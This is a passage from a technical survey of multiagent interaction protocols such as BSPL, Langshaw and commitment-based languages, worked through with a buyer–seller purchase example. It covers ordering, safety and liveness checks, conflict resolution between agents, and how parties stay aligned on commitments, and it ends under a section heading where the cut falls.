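Some messages must follow a set order for reasons unrelated to what each agent knows. Once Bob and Sally have agreed on a price, payment and delivery could happen in either order, but a fast-food restaurant takes the money first and a traditional restaurant takes it last. To enforce such an order, Singh adds a parameter that acts as a token. The message that goes first marks the token "out", and the message that has to wait marks it "in". In Purchase, Deliver creates the token "dropOff" and Payment needs it, so Bob pays after delivery. In a fast-food version, Payment would instead create a token, perhaps "receipt", and Deliver would need it. A shop that sells alcohol could use a token for proof of age.

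This is largely the same as "then", except that a token has to reach the agent that waits for it. An ordering language lets the designer write the earlier rule that a warehouse must send a parcel only after Bob has paid Sally, even though the warehouse never sees the payment. In BSPL, the warehouse's message would mark the payment token "in", and if no message takes the token to the warehouse, the warehouse can never send the parcel. The designer can see the fault because the protocol can't finish, and can repair it by adding the missing message.

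### Completion, safety and liveness

An enactment is complete when every parameter in the protocol's own parameter line has a value. In Purchase, these are ID, item, price, decision and OK. The address and "dropOff" don't count, because they appear only inside messages. Reject supplies both a decision and OK, so a refusal ends the purchase. Accept supplies a decision but not OK, so the purchase stays open until Payment. If the designer left OK out of the parameter line, the purchase would be complete as soon as Bob accepted, before Sally had delivered anything.

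In BSPL, safety means that no enactment can give a parameter two values. The sending rule is enough to ensure this when one role sends both of the competing messages, as with Accept and Reject, but not when two roles send them. *Semantics and Verification of Information-Based Protocols* (Singh, 2012) gives an example in which a buyer who has ordered may cancel and the seller may send the goods, and both messages supply the "outcome". If Bob, the buyer, cancels while Sally, the seller, ships, both have followed the rule because neither's history contained an outcome, but the order now has two outcomes.

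Competing messages from different roles can still be safe if an earlier choice by a single role determines which of them can be sent. In another of Singh's examples, a buyer's rejection and a shipper's delivery both supply the outcome. Delivery needs an address, which only an acceptance provides, and acceptance excludes rejection because the two share a parameter called "response". If the designer deletes "response", the buyer may send both an acceptance and a rejection, and the shipper may deliver an order that the buyer has rejected. Singh counts this protocol as unsafe even though no sensible buyer would send both, because only the specification limits what a buyer may send.

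*Tango* (Singh and Christie, 2021) shows a safe way to allow cancellation. Shipping marks as "nil" a parameter that a cancellation creates, so Sally can't ship once the cancellation has reached her. Cancelling marks as "nil" a parameter that a shipment creates, so Bob can't cancel once he has the goods. The two messages may still cross, but now only Sally supplies the outcome, by acknowledging either the cancellation or the payment. If she has already shipped, she can't acknowledge a cancellation, so the purchase can complete only if Bob pays.

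A failure of liveness can be easy to miss. In the version with a shipper, the designer might forget the message that passes the address from seller to shipper. If the buyer rejects, the protocol still completes, so a quick test might find nothing wrong. If the buyer accepts, the protocol can't complete, because the shipper never gets an address and the buyer can no longer reject. To find such dead ends, Singh assumes that agents leave no possible message unsent and that the network loses nothing. If an enactment still stops before completing, the protocol isn't live. A live protocol can therefore stall in practice if an agent decides not to send a message.

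Singh's 2012 checker turns a protocol into a list of logical clauses, such as that Sally either never sends an offer or learned the item beforehand. The checker adds clauses that describe a fault, such as two roles both supplying the outcome, and passes the list to a satisfiability solver, a program that looks for a way to make every clause true at once. A solution is an example of the fault, and if there is no solution, the protocol can't have that fault. The protocol for a purchase with a shipper took 99 clauses across all the checks.

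Another method is to generate the possible enactments and inspect them, but flexible protocols allow events to happen in a huge number of orders. Singh and Christie reduce the number by looking for events that can block each other. If Bob's payment and Sally's shipment can't block each other, the histories have the same contents whichever happens first, so the software follows only one order. If one event might block the other, the software follows both orders. Singh and Christie argue that every full run still has an equivalent in the smaller set.

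For a protocol from a healthcare standard for ordering laboratory tests, the number of states fell from 59,259 to 69 and the checking time fell from 71 seconds to 76 milliseconds, which is fast enough for a designer to run the checks after every edit.

### Silence, changed prices and long listings

The sending rule determines which messages an agent may send but doesn't require it to send any. After Sally delivers, Bob may pay, but he breaks no rule of Purchase if he never does. This is deliberate, since Singh holds that a protocol can never require an agent to send a message, and BSPL has no way to require a buyer to answer an offer.

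BSPL's developers reply that duties belong in a separate layer that refers to the messages. In an example from Chopra and colleagues, Bob's acceptance commits him to pay within three days of delivery if Sally delivers within three days of the acceptance. *Tosca* (2017) describes a tool that takes a BSPL protocol and generates another protocol to keep the parties aligned on a commitment.

BSPL is a firm basis for such a layer because the ID, item and price can't change between the promise and the payment. But someone who has only the BSPL text can't tell that Bob owes anything, so the parties have to publish both layers.

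Sally can also send Bob reminders. Chopra and colleagues give a policy under which the seller resends the shipment message each day until the payment arrives or she has tried five times. The repeated messages can't disrupt the purchase, though they can't make Bob pay.

Fixed values also make updates difficult. Sally can't cut the price of the figs from $10 to $8 within enactment 1, because the price already has a value and Offer marks it "out". Chopra and colleagues get the effect of an update by adding a version number to the key, so that the price is $10 in version 1 and $8 in version 2. Singh also extends the key in an insurance example, combining the policy number with the claim so that one policy can support any number of claims.

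However, the markings don't cover what the offers mean, so they don't determine whether Sally's $8 offer withdraws her $10 offer. Both prices remain in Bob's history, and Sally can keep issuing new versions unless the designer adds a message that rules them out.

The restriction prevents some misunderstandings. If Sally could overwrite the price, Bob might accept $10 while the change to $8 was on its way, and they would disagree about what he had accepted. With versions, his acceptance specifies which one he means. Versions would also help with the hazard in the Universal Commerce Protocol, where a request to complete a purchase can overtake a change to the order. A completion request that specified a version couldn't be mistaken for approval of the old order. HAPN does allow overwriting, but it relies on both agents seeing the change at the same instant. Chopra and colleagues describe the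 choice as a tradeoff between an unfamiliar way of modelling and unrealistic assumptions about the network. For agents on the open internet, the unfamiliar modelling seems the better choice.

The complaint that BSPL specifications become unwieldy is harder to answer, and BSPL's own developers share it. Singh, Christie and Chopra (2026) write in *Langshaw* that BSPL mixes the content of messages with their coordination, and that its flexibility comes at the expense of being unwieldy. The "decision" parameter in Purchase is a small example. It has little to do with what accepting or rejecting means and is there to stop Bob from doing both. Larger protocols need more such parameters, along with extra messages to carry values to roles that would otherwise never learn them. Basic BSPL also can't send one message to several roles, so the designer has to write a separate message for each.

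Chopra and colleagues compare BSPL to assembly language, which programmers normally leave to a compiler. They propose that the designer write in a higher-level language such as Langshaw, stating only that two acts conflict, and that software generate the BSPL with the necessary markings and messages. They accept that people shouldn't have to write large BSPL protocols by hand, but they keep the sending rule and the checks, which also apply to generated protocols.

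There is little evidence on how hard BSPL is to use. In the 2020 comparison, BSPL was the only language to satisfy all seven criteria, but its developers chose the criteria and deliberately left out ease of use and tool support. Winikoff and colleagues called BSPL "more of a core calculus than a usable notation", based on their own experience of writing protocols in it. Their user study covered HAPN and two other notations but not BSPL.

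## Deciding between acts that clash

BSPL's sending rule stops an agent from contradicting itself, but it doesn't always stop two agents from contradicting each other, as when Bob cancels an order while Sally ships it. Another rule must then determine which act counts. The network or a shared store can apply this rule, or the protocol can let a single agent decide or rank the agents.

### Letting the infrastructure choose

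The simplest way to settle a clash is to use a shared store that handles requests one at a time. If Bob's cancellation arrives first, the store accepts it and rejects Sally's shipment, and everyone sees the same result. Singh and colleagues object that such a "synchronizer" avoids the contradiction only by forcing an arbitrary order. Whether Bob gets his figs depends on whose message arrived first, which has nothing to do with the deal.

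When all the agents work for one owner, any order of acts may be good enough. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a clash between two language-model agents on a live computing cluster. One had to repair every service running a faulty software version, and it found three. The other had to copy one of those services for a trial release, and it read the version number before the repair. Both reported success, but the copy had the faulty version. The result would have been correct if either agent had finished before the other started. The agents never wrote to the same object, so dividing the objects between them beforehand wouldn't have helped.

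Databases have standard ways to make simultaneous work come out as if it had happened in sequence, but they assume that each job is quick, and an agent may think for minutes. Lyu and colleagues compared several methods on ten workloads where agents got in each other's way:

- Without coordination, agents passed 13% of trials.
- Locking, which makes an agent wait for objects that another is using, led to 0.81 deadlocks per trial and ran only 1.04 times as fast as one agent at a time.
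- Restarting any agent whose information had gone out of date was slower than one agent at a time and used 1.83 times as many tokens.
- Their own system fixes an order at the start, notifies an agent when something it has read changes, and lets it repair its plan. It ran 1.4 times as fast as one agent at a time, with correctness within 5% of that baseline.

Their system also has to undo actions that took effect in the wrong order. That works for a configuration file but is harder when Sally has already handed a parcel to a haulier.

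A referee can also look at what the agents wrote. Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab (2026), in *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, consider agents that store contradictory claims in a shared memory. Many systems keep whichever claim came last ("last write wins"). Their software instead scores each claim on its recency, its evidence and the agent's past reliability in that subject, and keeps both claims if the scores are nearly equal. On a question-answering test, it replaced a correct answer with a wrong one 4 times, against 54 for last write wins, but it decided only 21% of the cases, against 89% for last write wins. This caution makes sense for disputes about facts, but whether a cancellation or a shipment should stand depends on who has the right to decide, which better evidence doesn't settle.

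### One owner for each decision

A protocol can let one of the parties decide between acts that clash. Chopra, Christie and Singh, in *Requirement Patterns for Engineering Multiagent Interaction Protocols*, call one such design "Concede". Sally may withdraw an offer while Bob is paying for it, and Bob's act decides whether the sale goes ahead. If he has already told his bank to pay when the withdrawal arrives, the sale goes ahead. If the withdrawal arrives first, he may no longer pay, and his acknowledgement ends the deal. Paying and acknowledging are both Bob's acts, so he can avoid doing both by checking only his own history. If the sale goes ahead and Sally can't supply the goods, she can still refund him.

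This needs no referee, but Sally doesn't know whether her withdrawal worked until she hears from Bob or his bank. She also can't see when it reached him, so if Bob wants the old price, he could pay after reading the withdrawal and pretend that the messages had crossed.

Single ownership is also restrictive. Bob usually chooses the item and Sally usually sets the price, but Sally might propose an item, or Bob might name what he will pay. A designer who wants to allow this needs a rule for when both act at once.

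### Ranked authority in Langshaw

Langshaw, named after Austin's middle name, lets agents share authority in order of rank. The designer describes communicative acts, not messages, and imagines one shared record called the social state. This record is the set of all the acts that have succeeded so far, and nothing is ever removed from it. The Langshaw version of Purchase has three roles and six actions:

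| Action | Who performs it | What it contains, besides the ID | Earlier act it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFQ (request for quotation) | Buyer | item | none |
| Quote | Seller | item, price | none |
| Accept | Buyer | item, price, address | none |
| Reject | Buyer | nothing else | Quote |
| Instruct | Seller | item, address, fee | Accept |
| Deliver | Shipper | item, address | Instruct |

A purchase is complete once the social state contains Reject or Deliver. As in BSPL, each attribute, such as the item or price, has only one value per enactment, and later acts must reuse it. Three kinds of clause then settle who may do what:

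| Clause | Meaning in Purchase |
|---|---|
| sayso: Buyer > Seller for item | Either may set the item, but Buyer outranks Seller |
| sayso: Seller > Buyer for price | Either may set the price, but Seller outranks Buyer |
| sayso: Buyer for address, Seller for fee | Nobody else may set these |
| nono: Accept and Reject; Reject and Deliver | The two acts in each pair exclude each other |
| nogo: Reject blocks Instruct | After a rejection, Seller can't instruct the shipper |

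Agents attempt actions in steps. An attempt fails if a higher-ranked agent tries to set any of the same attributes in the same step. A failed attempt has no effect on the social state.

Suppose Bob requests figs and, in the same step and under the same ID, Sally quotes $10 for jam. Both acts set the item, and Bob outranks Sally on the item, so his request succeeds and her whole quote fails, including the price. She can quote for figs in the next step. The rule depends on rank, not the values, so her quote would have failed even if it had been for figs.

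Suppose that nothing has been set, and Bob attempts to accept figs at $8 while Sally quotes $10 for jam. (Accept doesn't depend on Quote, so Bob can use it as an opening bid.) Both acts set the item and the price. Bob's fails because Sally outranks him on price, and Sally's fails because Bob outranks her on the item. The social state doesn't change, so if they both repeat their acts, both will fail again. Bob can break the deadlock by sending a plain request, which sets only the item and which Sally can't override. After that, only the price is open, and Sally's quote wins any clash over it.

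Rank matters only within a step. If Sally's quote for jam is already in the social state, Bob can't change the item to figs under that ID, although he outranks her on it. The length of a step therefore matters. In *Peach*, a programming model for Langshaw agents, Chopra, Christie and Singh (2026) describe a server that collects attempts for anything from milliseconds to days and then settles them together. If the server instead settles each attempt on arrival, no two attempts share a step, so the first to arrive wins regardless of rank. In the Langshaw model of the Universal Commerce Protocol's checkout, cancelling an order can clash with completing it. Christie and colleagues note that a server that collects attempts can let the merchant choose between the two.

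Longer steps give higher-ranked agents time to use their authority, much as a tenant may have the first right to buy a house. If the server also shows them pending attempts, they can wait to see what others want before they act. Chopra and colleagues warn that in financial markets this would let higher-ranked agents trade ahead of lower-ranked ones.

### Deleting one line

A nono blocks an act once the other act of the pair is in the social state, but it doesn't always stop two agents from performing both in the same step. Singh and colleagues designed it this way because agents without a central referee can't prevent such a clash as they act, so the protocol has to keep it from arising. A nogo is looser because it rules out only one order of the two acts. They can still happen together or in the reverse order.

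Purchase is safe for the same reason as the BSPL version with a shipper: delivery depends on an acceptance, which rules out a rejection. If the designer deletes the nono between Accept and Reject, this can happen:

1. Sally quotes, and Bob accepts and gives his address.
2. Sally instructs the shipper.
3. Bob attempts to reject the quote, which his acceptance no longer prevents. In the same step, the shipper attempts to deliver.
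4. The two acts share no attribute that is still open, so rank doesn't decide between them. Both succeed.

The social state now contains both Reject and Deliver, although the protocol still has a nono between them. The nogo doesn't help either, because Sally instructed the shipper before Bob rejected.

Sayso and nono can resolve the clash between a cancellation and a shipment. The designer could put a nono between the two acts, give both an "outcome" attribute, and rank Seller above Buyer on it. If the acts fall in the same step, the shipment succeeds and the cancellation fails. If one act happens first, the nono blocks the other.

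### Checking every enactment

Singh and colleagues' checker looks for such faults with a tableau, a tree of the ways an enactment can unfold. The root is an empty social state. Each branch adds a set of actions that can succeed together, and it ends when no agent can do anything more.

To test liveness, the checker assumes that some enactment never completes and looks for a branch consistent with that assumption. Purchase has none, because every branch ends in Reject or Deliver. It would have one if the designer forgot to give Seller sayso over the fee, because after Bob accepted, Sally couldn't instruct the shipper and Bob could no longer reject. To test safety, the checker looks for a branch in which two different agents have performed the two acts of a nono pair. The version with the deleted line has such a branch.

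Much like Singh and Christie's tool for BSPL, the checker keeps the tree small by trying different orders only for actions that might interfere with each other. It also tries two such actions together if they are a nono pair that rank wouldn't settle. Testing liveness took about half a second for Purchase and 0.9 seconds for the unsafe version.

A protocol can pass the safety and liveness checks and still be useless. If nobody has sayso over the address, Bob can never accept, but the protocol passes because every enactment can still end in rejection. The checking tool for BSPL protocols in *Requirement Patterns* lets a designer check further requirements, such as having at least one enactment in which an offer leads to acceptance, payment and delivery.

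### From shared state to messages

Agents on an ordinary network have no shared social state unless someone runs a server to hold it. Compiling the Langshaw protocol into BSPL removes the need for that server, because each agent then works from its local history. The compilation turns actions into messages and attributes into parameters. It also adds parameters that stop an agent from sending a message if its history already contains a conflicting act.

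Sayso is harder to translate, because agents that act separately have no common step in which to compare attempts. Chopra and colleagues have the lower-ranked agent ask first. Suppose Bob wants to accept at $10 and doesn't know of any quote:

1. Bob asks Sally for approval to set the price, and his acceptance waits.
2. If Sally hasn't quoted, she can approve. That gives up her own right to set the price, and Bob sends his acceptance at $10.
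3. If she has already quoted $20, her quote tells Bob that his request has failed. He can then accept at $20.

Approval adds two messages and a wait, and if Sally neither approves nor quotes, Bob's acceptance stays pending indefinitely. When more than two roles share an attribute, the request has to go up the ranking one role at a time. With five roles, a request from the lowest takes four messages to reach the highest, and the approval is a fifth. The compiled protocol also needs a separate copy of a message for each role that must know about an act. The highest-ranked agent doesn't have to ask anyone, so a good ranking puts the agent that usually sets a value at the top.

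Singh and colleagues argue that every run of the compiled protocol matches a run of the original Langshaw protocol. Compilation therefore doesn't repair a faulty design. In the unsafe Purchase, Bob's rejection and the shipper's delivery can still cross, because neither agent's history contains the other's act.

The checks also can't show whether the ranking is fair. If the designer ranked Buyer above Seller on price, Purchase would still be safe and live, but Bob's price would win whenever he and Sally named prices at the same time. Sally would have to notice that before she agreed to use the protocol.

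## Commitments that messages create

In a commitment protocol, the state of the conversation is the set of outstanding commitments, so an agent works out how far a purchase has got by checking who still owes what to whom. Langshaw's social state and a BSPL agent's history don't include commitments.

### The parts of a promise

A social commitment is a promise that one agent owes another, visible to both. The usual notation has four parts:

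C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent)

The debtor promises the creditor that if the antecedent comes true, the consequent will come true. When Sally offers Bob figs for $10, she creates C(Sally, Bob, $10 paid, figs delivered). She doesn't have to do anything yet. If Bob pays, his payment detaches the commitment, which means that the condition falls away and Sally owes the figs outright. Delivery then discharges the commitment, and it no longer holds. Chopra and Singh give these rules, with ⊤ for a condition that is already true:

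- **Detach**: C(x, y, r, u) and r together give C(x, y, ⊤, u).
- **Discharge**: u ends both C(x, y, r, u) and C(x, y, ⊤, u).

The discharge rule doesn't include r. Sally may send the figs before Bob pays, and that fulfils her promise, but Bob owes her $10 only if he has promised to pay.

Agents can also change commitments, and each operation belongs to one side:

| Operation | Who performs it | Example |
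|---|---|---|
| Create | Debtor | Sally offers figs for $10 |
| Cancel | Debtor | Sally withdraws the offer |
| Release | Creditor | Bob rejects the offer |
| Delegate | Debtor | Sally passes the duty to supply Bob to another seller |
| Assign | Creditor | Bob transfers his claim on the figs to his sister |

No agent can create a commitment that binds someone else. Sally can delegate only if the other seller has already promised her to accept such instructions, and that seller then makes its own commitment to Bob. Definitions differ on whether delegation releases Sally from her own commitment. Chopra and Singh, in *Nonmonotonic Commitment Machines*, replace her commitment with the new seller's, while their textbook definition requires only that the new commitment hold. The difference matters to Bob if the new seller fails to deliver.

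A debtor violates a commitment if the creditor has met the condition and the debtor doesn't do its part. Without a deadline, nobody can tell when that has happened, because the debtor can always claim that it is about to act.

### A purchase with dates

In Chopra and Singh's version of Purchase, Offer creates the seller's commitment, and Accept creates the buyer's, C(Bob, Sally, figs delivered, $10 paid). Reject releases the seller. Deliver reports that the figs have been handed over, and Payment reports that the money has. These reports detach or discharge the commitments that depend on those facts.

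Cupid, a language for specifying commitments, adds deadlines. Chopra, Baldoni and colleagues (2025), in *Azorus*, give a Cupid specification for a purchase. With days as the unit, and with Bob paying Sally directly and not through a bank, its main terms are:

- An offer commits Sally to ship within five days of payment, if Bob pays the price within five days of the offer.
- An acceptance commits Bob to pay the price within five days of shipment, if Sally ships within five days of the acceptance.
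- The offer also commits Sally to refund Bob within two days if she breaks her promise to ship.

Suppose Sally offers figs for $10 on 1 June:

| Date | Event | What Sally owes Bob | What Bob owes Sally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June | Sally sends Offer | Figs, if he pays before 6 June | Nothing |
| 2 June | Bob sends Accept | Figs, if he pays before 6 June | $10, if she ships before 7 June |
| 4 June | Sally ships | Nothing | $10, before 9 June |
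| 8 June | Bob pays | Nothing | Nothing |

Bob therefore owes the money once Sally ships, not on acceptance, and his deadline runs from the shipment. If he hasn't paid by 9 June, he is in breach, and paying on 10 June doesn't undo that. Sending only $8 would also be a breach. If Sally hadn't shipped before 7 June, Bob's commitment would have expired without a breach by anyone.

The breach of one commitment can be the antecedent of another, as with the refund. Chopra and Singh call this pattern compensation. They recommend it for every commitment, but the debtor can break a promise of compensation too, so at some point the creditor has to turn to an outside authority. eBay, for example, can suspend a winning bidder who doesn't pay.

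On 3 June, in this example, neither party has to do anything. If Sally waits for the money while Bob waits for the figs, both commitments expire and neither party is at fault. Chopra and colleagues don't regard this as a defect, since each agent is free to wait, and a buyer who trusts the seller or has little at stake may choose to move first. They also describe a "waterfall" version, in which the offer promises shipment in return for acceptance, and the acceptance promises payment in return for shipment. Bob's acceptance then detaches Sally's commitment, and she is in breach if she doesn't ship. The purchase follows its usual order without any rule about order, because each promise commits one party to the next step.

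### Commitment machines

A protocol can also let agents work out their possible moves from the commitments. In *Commitment Machines*, Yolum and Singh define a machine with a set of states, a set of actions and a set of acceptable final states. Each state is described by the facts and commitments that hold in it, and each action by the facts and commitments it adds. Unlike a finite state machine, it doesn't list the transitions between states. An agent in state q that performs an action with effect e can move to state r if r follows logically from q and e together.

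Their example is NetBill, a protocol for selling software and documents online. The customer requests a quote, the merchant quotes a price, the customer accepts, the merchant sends the goods in encrypted form, the customer pays, and the merchant sends a receipt with the decryption key. A quote makes two promises: to send the goods if the customer accepts, and to send a receipt if the customer pays. The customer's acceptance is itself a promise to pay if the goods arrive. From the quote onwards, each step follows from these promises:

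1. The customer accepts. This meets the condition on the merchant's first promise, so the merchant owes the goods.
2. The merchant sends the goods. This settles the merchant's debt and meets the condition on the customer's promise, so the customer owes the price.
3. The customer pays. This settles the customer's debt and meets the condition on the merchant's second promise, so the merchant owes a receipt.
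4. The merchant sends the receipt, and nobody owes anything.

The same reasoning covers steps that a fixed order would forbid:

| Shortcut | What the parties owe afterwards |
|---|---|
| The merchant quotes a price before anyone asks | The merchant's two promises stand, and the customer owes nothing |
| The customer accepts before seeing a quote | The customer will owe the price if the goods arrive |
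| The merchant sends the goods unasked, as with trial software | The customer owes nothing, and the merchant will owe a receipt if the customer pays |

In *Flexible Protocol Specification and Execution*, Yolum and Singh (2002) used a planning program to find routes through a protocol. They asked it to get from an empty starting state to one in which the customer has the goods and owes the price. It returned two runs, one with a quote, an acceptance and the goods, and another without the quote. An agent can plan again during a deal if something unexpected happens. A run is complete when no unconditional commitment remains, so an unpaid debt at the end is evidence of who broke the protocol.

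Yolum and Singh also show how to compile a commitment machine into an ordinary finite state machine, so agents that can't reason in logic can still take part. They prove that the compiled machine never allows a run that the commitment machine forbids. It allows every run that the commitment machine allows only if the commitment machine meets some further restrictions.

Chopra and Singh's purchase protocol even lets Bob pay before Sally makes an offer. If she later offers the figs at the price he has paid, the detach rule applies immediately and she owes him the figs. If she never makes an offer, she has his money but no commitment to him.

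### Gaps in the early rules

Winikoff, Liu and Harland, in *Enhancing Commitment Machines*, found that the original rules could end a deal in an undesirable state. In one case, a customer receives a quote and pays without first accepting it. The merchant promised to send the goods in return for an acceptance, not a payment, and so owes only the receipt. Once the merchant sends the receipt, the deal is formally over, but the customer has no goods. They fixed this by treating a payment as implying the promise to pay that an acceptance makes, so that either one obliges the merchant to send the goods.

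In another case, the result depended on the order of events. A customer who accepted before the goods arrived owed the price, but one who accepted afterward owed nothing, because the original rule counted only deliveries made after the promise. Chopra and Singh's later detach rule avoids this because it requires only that the condition hold.

Yolum and Singh's version of NetBill mishandles early payment. A payment counts only if the goods have already been delivered, but the customer can send it sooner. The merchant would then have the customer's payment details, but the protocol would have no record of the payment.

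Winikoff and colleagues recommend that designers mark undesirable final states, such as goods delivered without payment, and check that no run can reach them. Checking only that a good outcome is possible would have missed all of these faults. Commitments make it easier to judge which runs are acceptable, but designers still need to examine the possible runs.

### Requests, time limits and the right to cancel

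Bob can't make Sally owe him anything by asking for it, so a request needs some status short of a commitment. Fornara and Colombetti (2002), in *Operational Specification of a Commitment-Based Agent Communication Language*, call it a precommitment. They treat each commitment as an object in a computer program, with a debtor, a creditor, a content, an optional condition and a current state. If Bob asks Sally to send figs by Friday and promises nothing in return, his request creates a precommitment with Sally as debtor:

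- If she accepts, it becomes a conditional commitment, and an active one once its condition is true. This request has no condition, so it becomes active immediately.
- If she rejects it, Bob withdraws it, or its time limit passes, it is cancelled.
- If she sends the figs without replying, it goes directly to "fulfilled".

An active commitment is fulfilled when its content turns out true and violated when its content turns out false. The content includes a time interval and a condition that must hold either throughout the interval or at least once during it. "The price will stay at $10 for a week" is violated as soon as the price changes. "The figs will arrive this week" is fulfilled when the figs arrive and violated if the week ends without them.

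In this scheme, only the creditor can cancel a conditional commitment, so Sally couldn't withdraw an offer that Bob hadn't yet taken up. Yolum and Singh instead let the debtor cancel, usually with a new commitment to compensate the creditor. Chopra and Singh's work on nonmonotonic commitment machines adds rules with exceptions. For example, a customer must normally keep the goods and pay for them, but may return damaged goods and cancel the debt.

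Fornara and Colombetti's rule is the better fit if an offer should bind the seller until it lapses. If sellers need to withdraw offers, the debtor, here the seller, needs the power to cancel, with limits on its use after the buyer has paid. Flores and Kremer's *A Principled Modular Approach to Construct Flexible Conversation Protocols* is stricter about how commitments begin. Every commitment needs a proposal and an acceptance, and a proposal obliges the hearer to reply.

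Fornara and Colombetti place commitments in a shared system where every agent can inspect them, and a "notifier" determines when their contents have become true or false. The agents would have to trust whoever ran that system.

### When debtor and creditor disagree

Without a common record, Bob and Sally each work out the commitments from the messages they have seen. *Multiagent Commitment Alignment* (Chopra and Singh, 2009) defines two agents as aligned if, whenever the creditor concludes that a commitment holds, the debtor does too. The debtor may also recognize commitments that the creditor doesn't, because this disappoints nobody. But if only Bob believes that Sally has promised him figs, he is left waiting for figs that she doesn't intend to send.

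Delays can break alignment even if both agents are well built and interpret every message in the same way. Suppose Sally offers Bob some figs, hears nothing and repeats the offer while his rejection is on its way to her. Bob sees the repeated offer last and thinks he can still buy the figs, but Sally sees the rejection last and thinks the matter is closed. Or suppose Bob pays while Sally's cancellation is on its way to him. He thinks he has bought the figs, and she thinks his money came too late.

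Chopra and Singh's solution changes how agents interpret such messages:

- **Repeated offers have no effect.** An agent ignores a commitment that has already held, or that follows from a stronger one that has held. Bob disregards the second offer, and both conclude that his rejection stands. If Sally really wants to offer the same deal again, she gives it a new identifier.
- **A rejection removes everything weaker.** If Bob rejects figs and jam for $10, he also rejects figs alone for $10. While the larger offer stands, rejecting only the smaller one has no effect.
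- **A rejection can arrive first.** If it overtakes the offer, the agents treat the offer as if it had already been made, so the offer has no effect when it comes.
- **Agents pass on news.** The creditor tells the debtor when the condition has been met, and the debtor tells the creditor when the promise has been kept.
- **The protocol ranks payment and cancellation.** If payment wins, Sally must restore the commitment when she receives Bob's money. If cancellation wins, Bob must release her when he learns of it.

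These rules provably keep the agents aligned in every possible run, and neither agent has to wait for the other's approval. Earlier proposals relied on acknowledgements, so a debtor needed the creditor's cooperation to cancel a promise.

The proof compares the agents only when they have no notifications left to send. If Bob has met a condition but hasn't told Sally, the theorem doesn't apply until he does. Aligned agents can still reach an unfair outcome. If cancellation takes precedence, Bob and Sally agree that she owes him no figs, but he has still paid $10, so the protocol also needs a refund commitment.

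### Messages that keep the parties aligned

Cupid treats a commitment as a set of queries on an agent's own database of messages. The queries return five kinds of event: created, detached, discharged, expired and violated. Bob's software can therefore find out what Sally owes him without a central record, but only from messages he has sent or received.

If a payment goes through an escrow service, which holds the customer's money until the goods arrive, the merchant may not see a message on which her own commitment depends. In an example from *Tosca*, a merchant promises to ship within five days of the customer's payment into escrow. Once the customer pays, the merchant has to ship from his point of view, but she doesn't know about the payment. The Tosca tool compares the commitment with the BSPL protocol, detects that the merchant is never informed of the payment, and adds a message in which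 the customer forwards the payment notice to her.

The escrow service has promised to pay the merchant once the merchant's commitment to the customer is discharged. To know when that happens, it must see the quote, the payment and the shipment, but it sees only the payment. Tosca adds messages that forward the other two. If the original protocol is safe and live, the extended one is too.

*Generalized commitment alignment* (Chopra and Singh, 2015) put this work into algorithms that the agents had to run. Tosca moves it into the protocol, so owners can still build their agents as they like. This makes alignment achievable, but it still depends on what the agents do, since the customer can neglect to forward the payment notice.

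Deadlines make alignment harder because a message may be sent before a deadline and received after it. In one of Tosca's cases, a shipment reaches the customer after the deadline, so he concludes that the merchant is in breach. The merchant used a separate shipper and can't tell that the goods were late until someone forwards that information.

### Goals, commitments and protocols in one agent

The Azorus programming model combines BSPL for messages, Cupid for commitments, and the Jason language for programming agents that have beliefs, goals and plans. The programmer writes the protocol, the commitments and the agent's plans. The software generates an adapter that uses the agent's own history to track which messages the agent may send and which commitments hold.

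Sally's plans can then refer directly to what she owes:

- If Bob's payment has detached her commitment and the figs are in stock, ship them.
- If it has detached her commitment and she has no figs, refund him.
- If she has missed the shipping deadline, refund him.

She can also look up the commitments that she will break within the next ten units of time and ship those orders first.

Chopra and colleagues argue for combining BSPL with commitments by showing what goes wrong when either is missing. With BSPL alone, a simple plan to ship after any payment doesn't account for payments that come after the offer has expired. With commitments alone, Sally's program can both ship the figs and refund the money, because nothing makes the two messages mutually exclusive. The BSPL protocol has only six messages but 658 distinct complete runs, too many for a programmer to handle one by one.

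This argument rests on program listings, without a trial that measures errors or programmers' time, but the faults in the listings are real. Azorus can also leave agents disagreeing about whether a deadline was met, because each agent's software stamps a message with the time it sends or receives it. If payment is due by the end of 8 June, and Bob sends it that day but Sally receives it on 9 June, his record shows it as on time and hers as late. Chopra and colleagues suggest adding alignment techniques such as Tosca's, but Azorus doesn't include them.

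### Orders that a promise leaves out

Critics object that commitments specify what an agent must achieve but not the order in which it must act, even when the order matters. Marengo, Baldoni and Baroglio (2011), in *Extend Commitment Protocols with Temporal Regulations*, give the example of a pharmacy that may supply a medicine only after the patient has obtained a prescription. An ordinary conditional commitment, with the prescription as antecedent and the medicine as consequent, obliges the pharmacy to supply a patient who has a prescription but doesn't forbid it from supplying one who has none. Supplying the medicine before the patient has a prescription would even discharge the commitment.

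Chopra and Singh reply that messages never naturally need ordering rules once their meaning is clear. They had found no convincing counterexample, although they accept that particular fields have conventions that a protocol should be able to express. The dispute is partly about words, because the prescription rule could count as a convention. But a pharmacy must follow the rule even though it comes from the law and not from the meaning of the messages.

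Marengo and colleagues keep commitments and add rules about time. One way they do this is to constrain the shared social state, using a logic for statements about sequences of events. For example, "paid before sent" allows goods to go out only after payment. The constraint refers to facts rather than particular messages, so the designer doesn't have to change it if a shop that takes cash starts to accept cards. A BSPL token would make early shipment impossible, but under this constraint the seller can still ship early and face a penalty. Marengo and colleagues report modelling MiFID, a European Union directive on investment services, in this way.

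Another way is to put the order inside the commitment. C(x, y, ⊤, a before b) commits x to bringing about both a and b, in that order, which makes x responsible for the order. Suppose a physician's referral must come before a surgeon's procedure, and the surgeon operates first. A general rule about order leaves open whether the physician was too slow or the surgeon too hasty. If the surgeon had committed to the order, the surgeon would be in breach.

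The two methods can conflict. In an example from Marengo and colleagues, a passenger must punch a ticket before boarding a train but promises someone to travel first and punch it afterwards, so keeping the promise breaks the rule. They leave detecting such conflicts to later work.

A debtor that promises events will happen in a certain order also needs to be able to bring that order about. Marengo and colleagues say that an agent controls an outcome if it can achieve that outcome through its own actions and the commitments others owe it, and that a commitment is safe if the debtor has enough control to keep it. By that standard, a warehouse shouldn't promise to send parcels only after payment unless it receives the payments itself or somebody has promised to tell it about them.

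## Duties to reply and to notify

If Bob asks Sally for figs and she doesn't reply, she has broken no rule under most of the purchase protocols described so far, because they let her either make an offer or stay silent. Other protocols require an agent to reply to a message it has received, or to notify its partners when it learns something they need to know. The duty to notify is harder to enforce because nobody else sees when the agent learns it.

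### Answering a request

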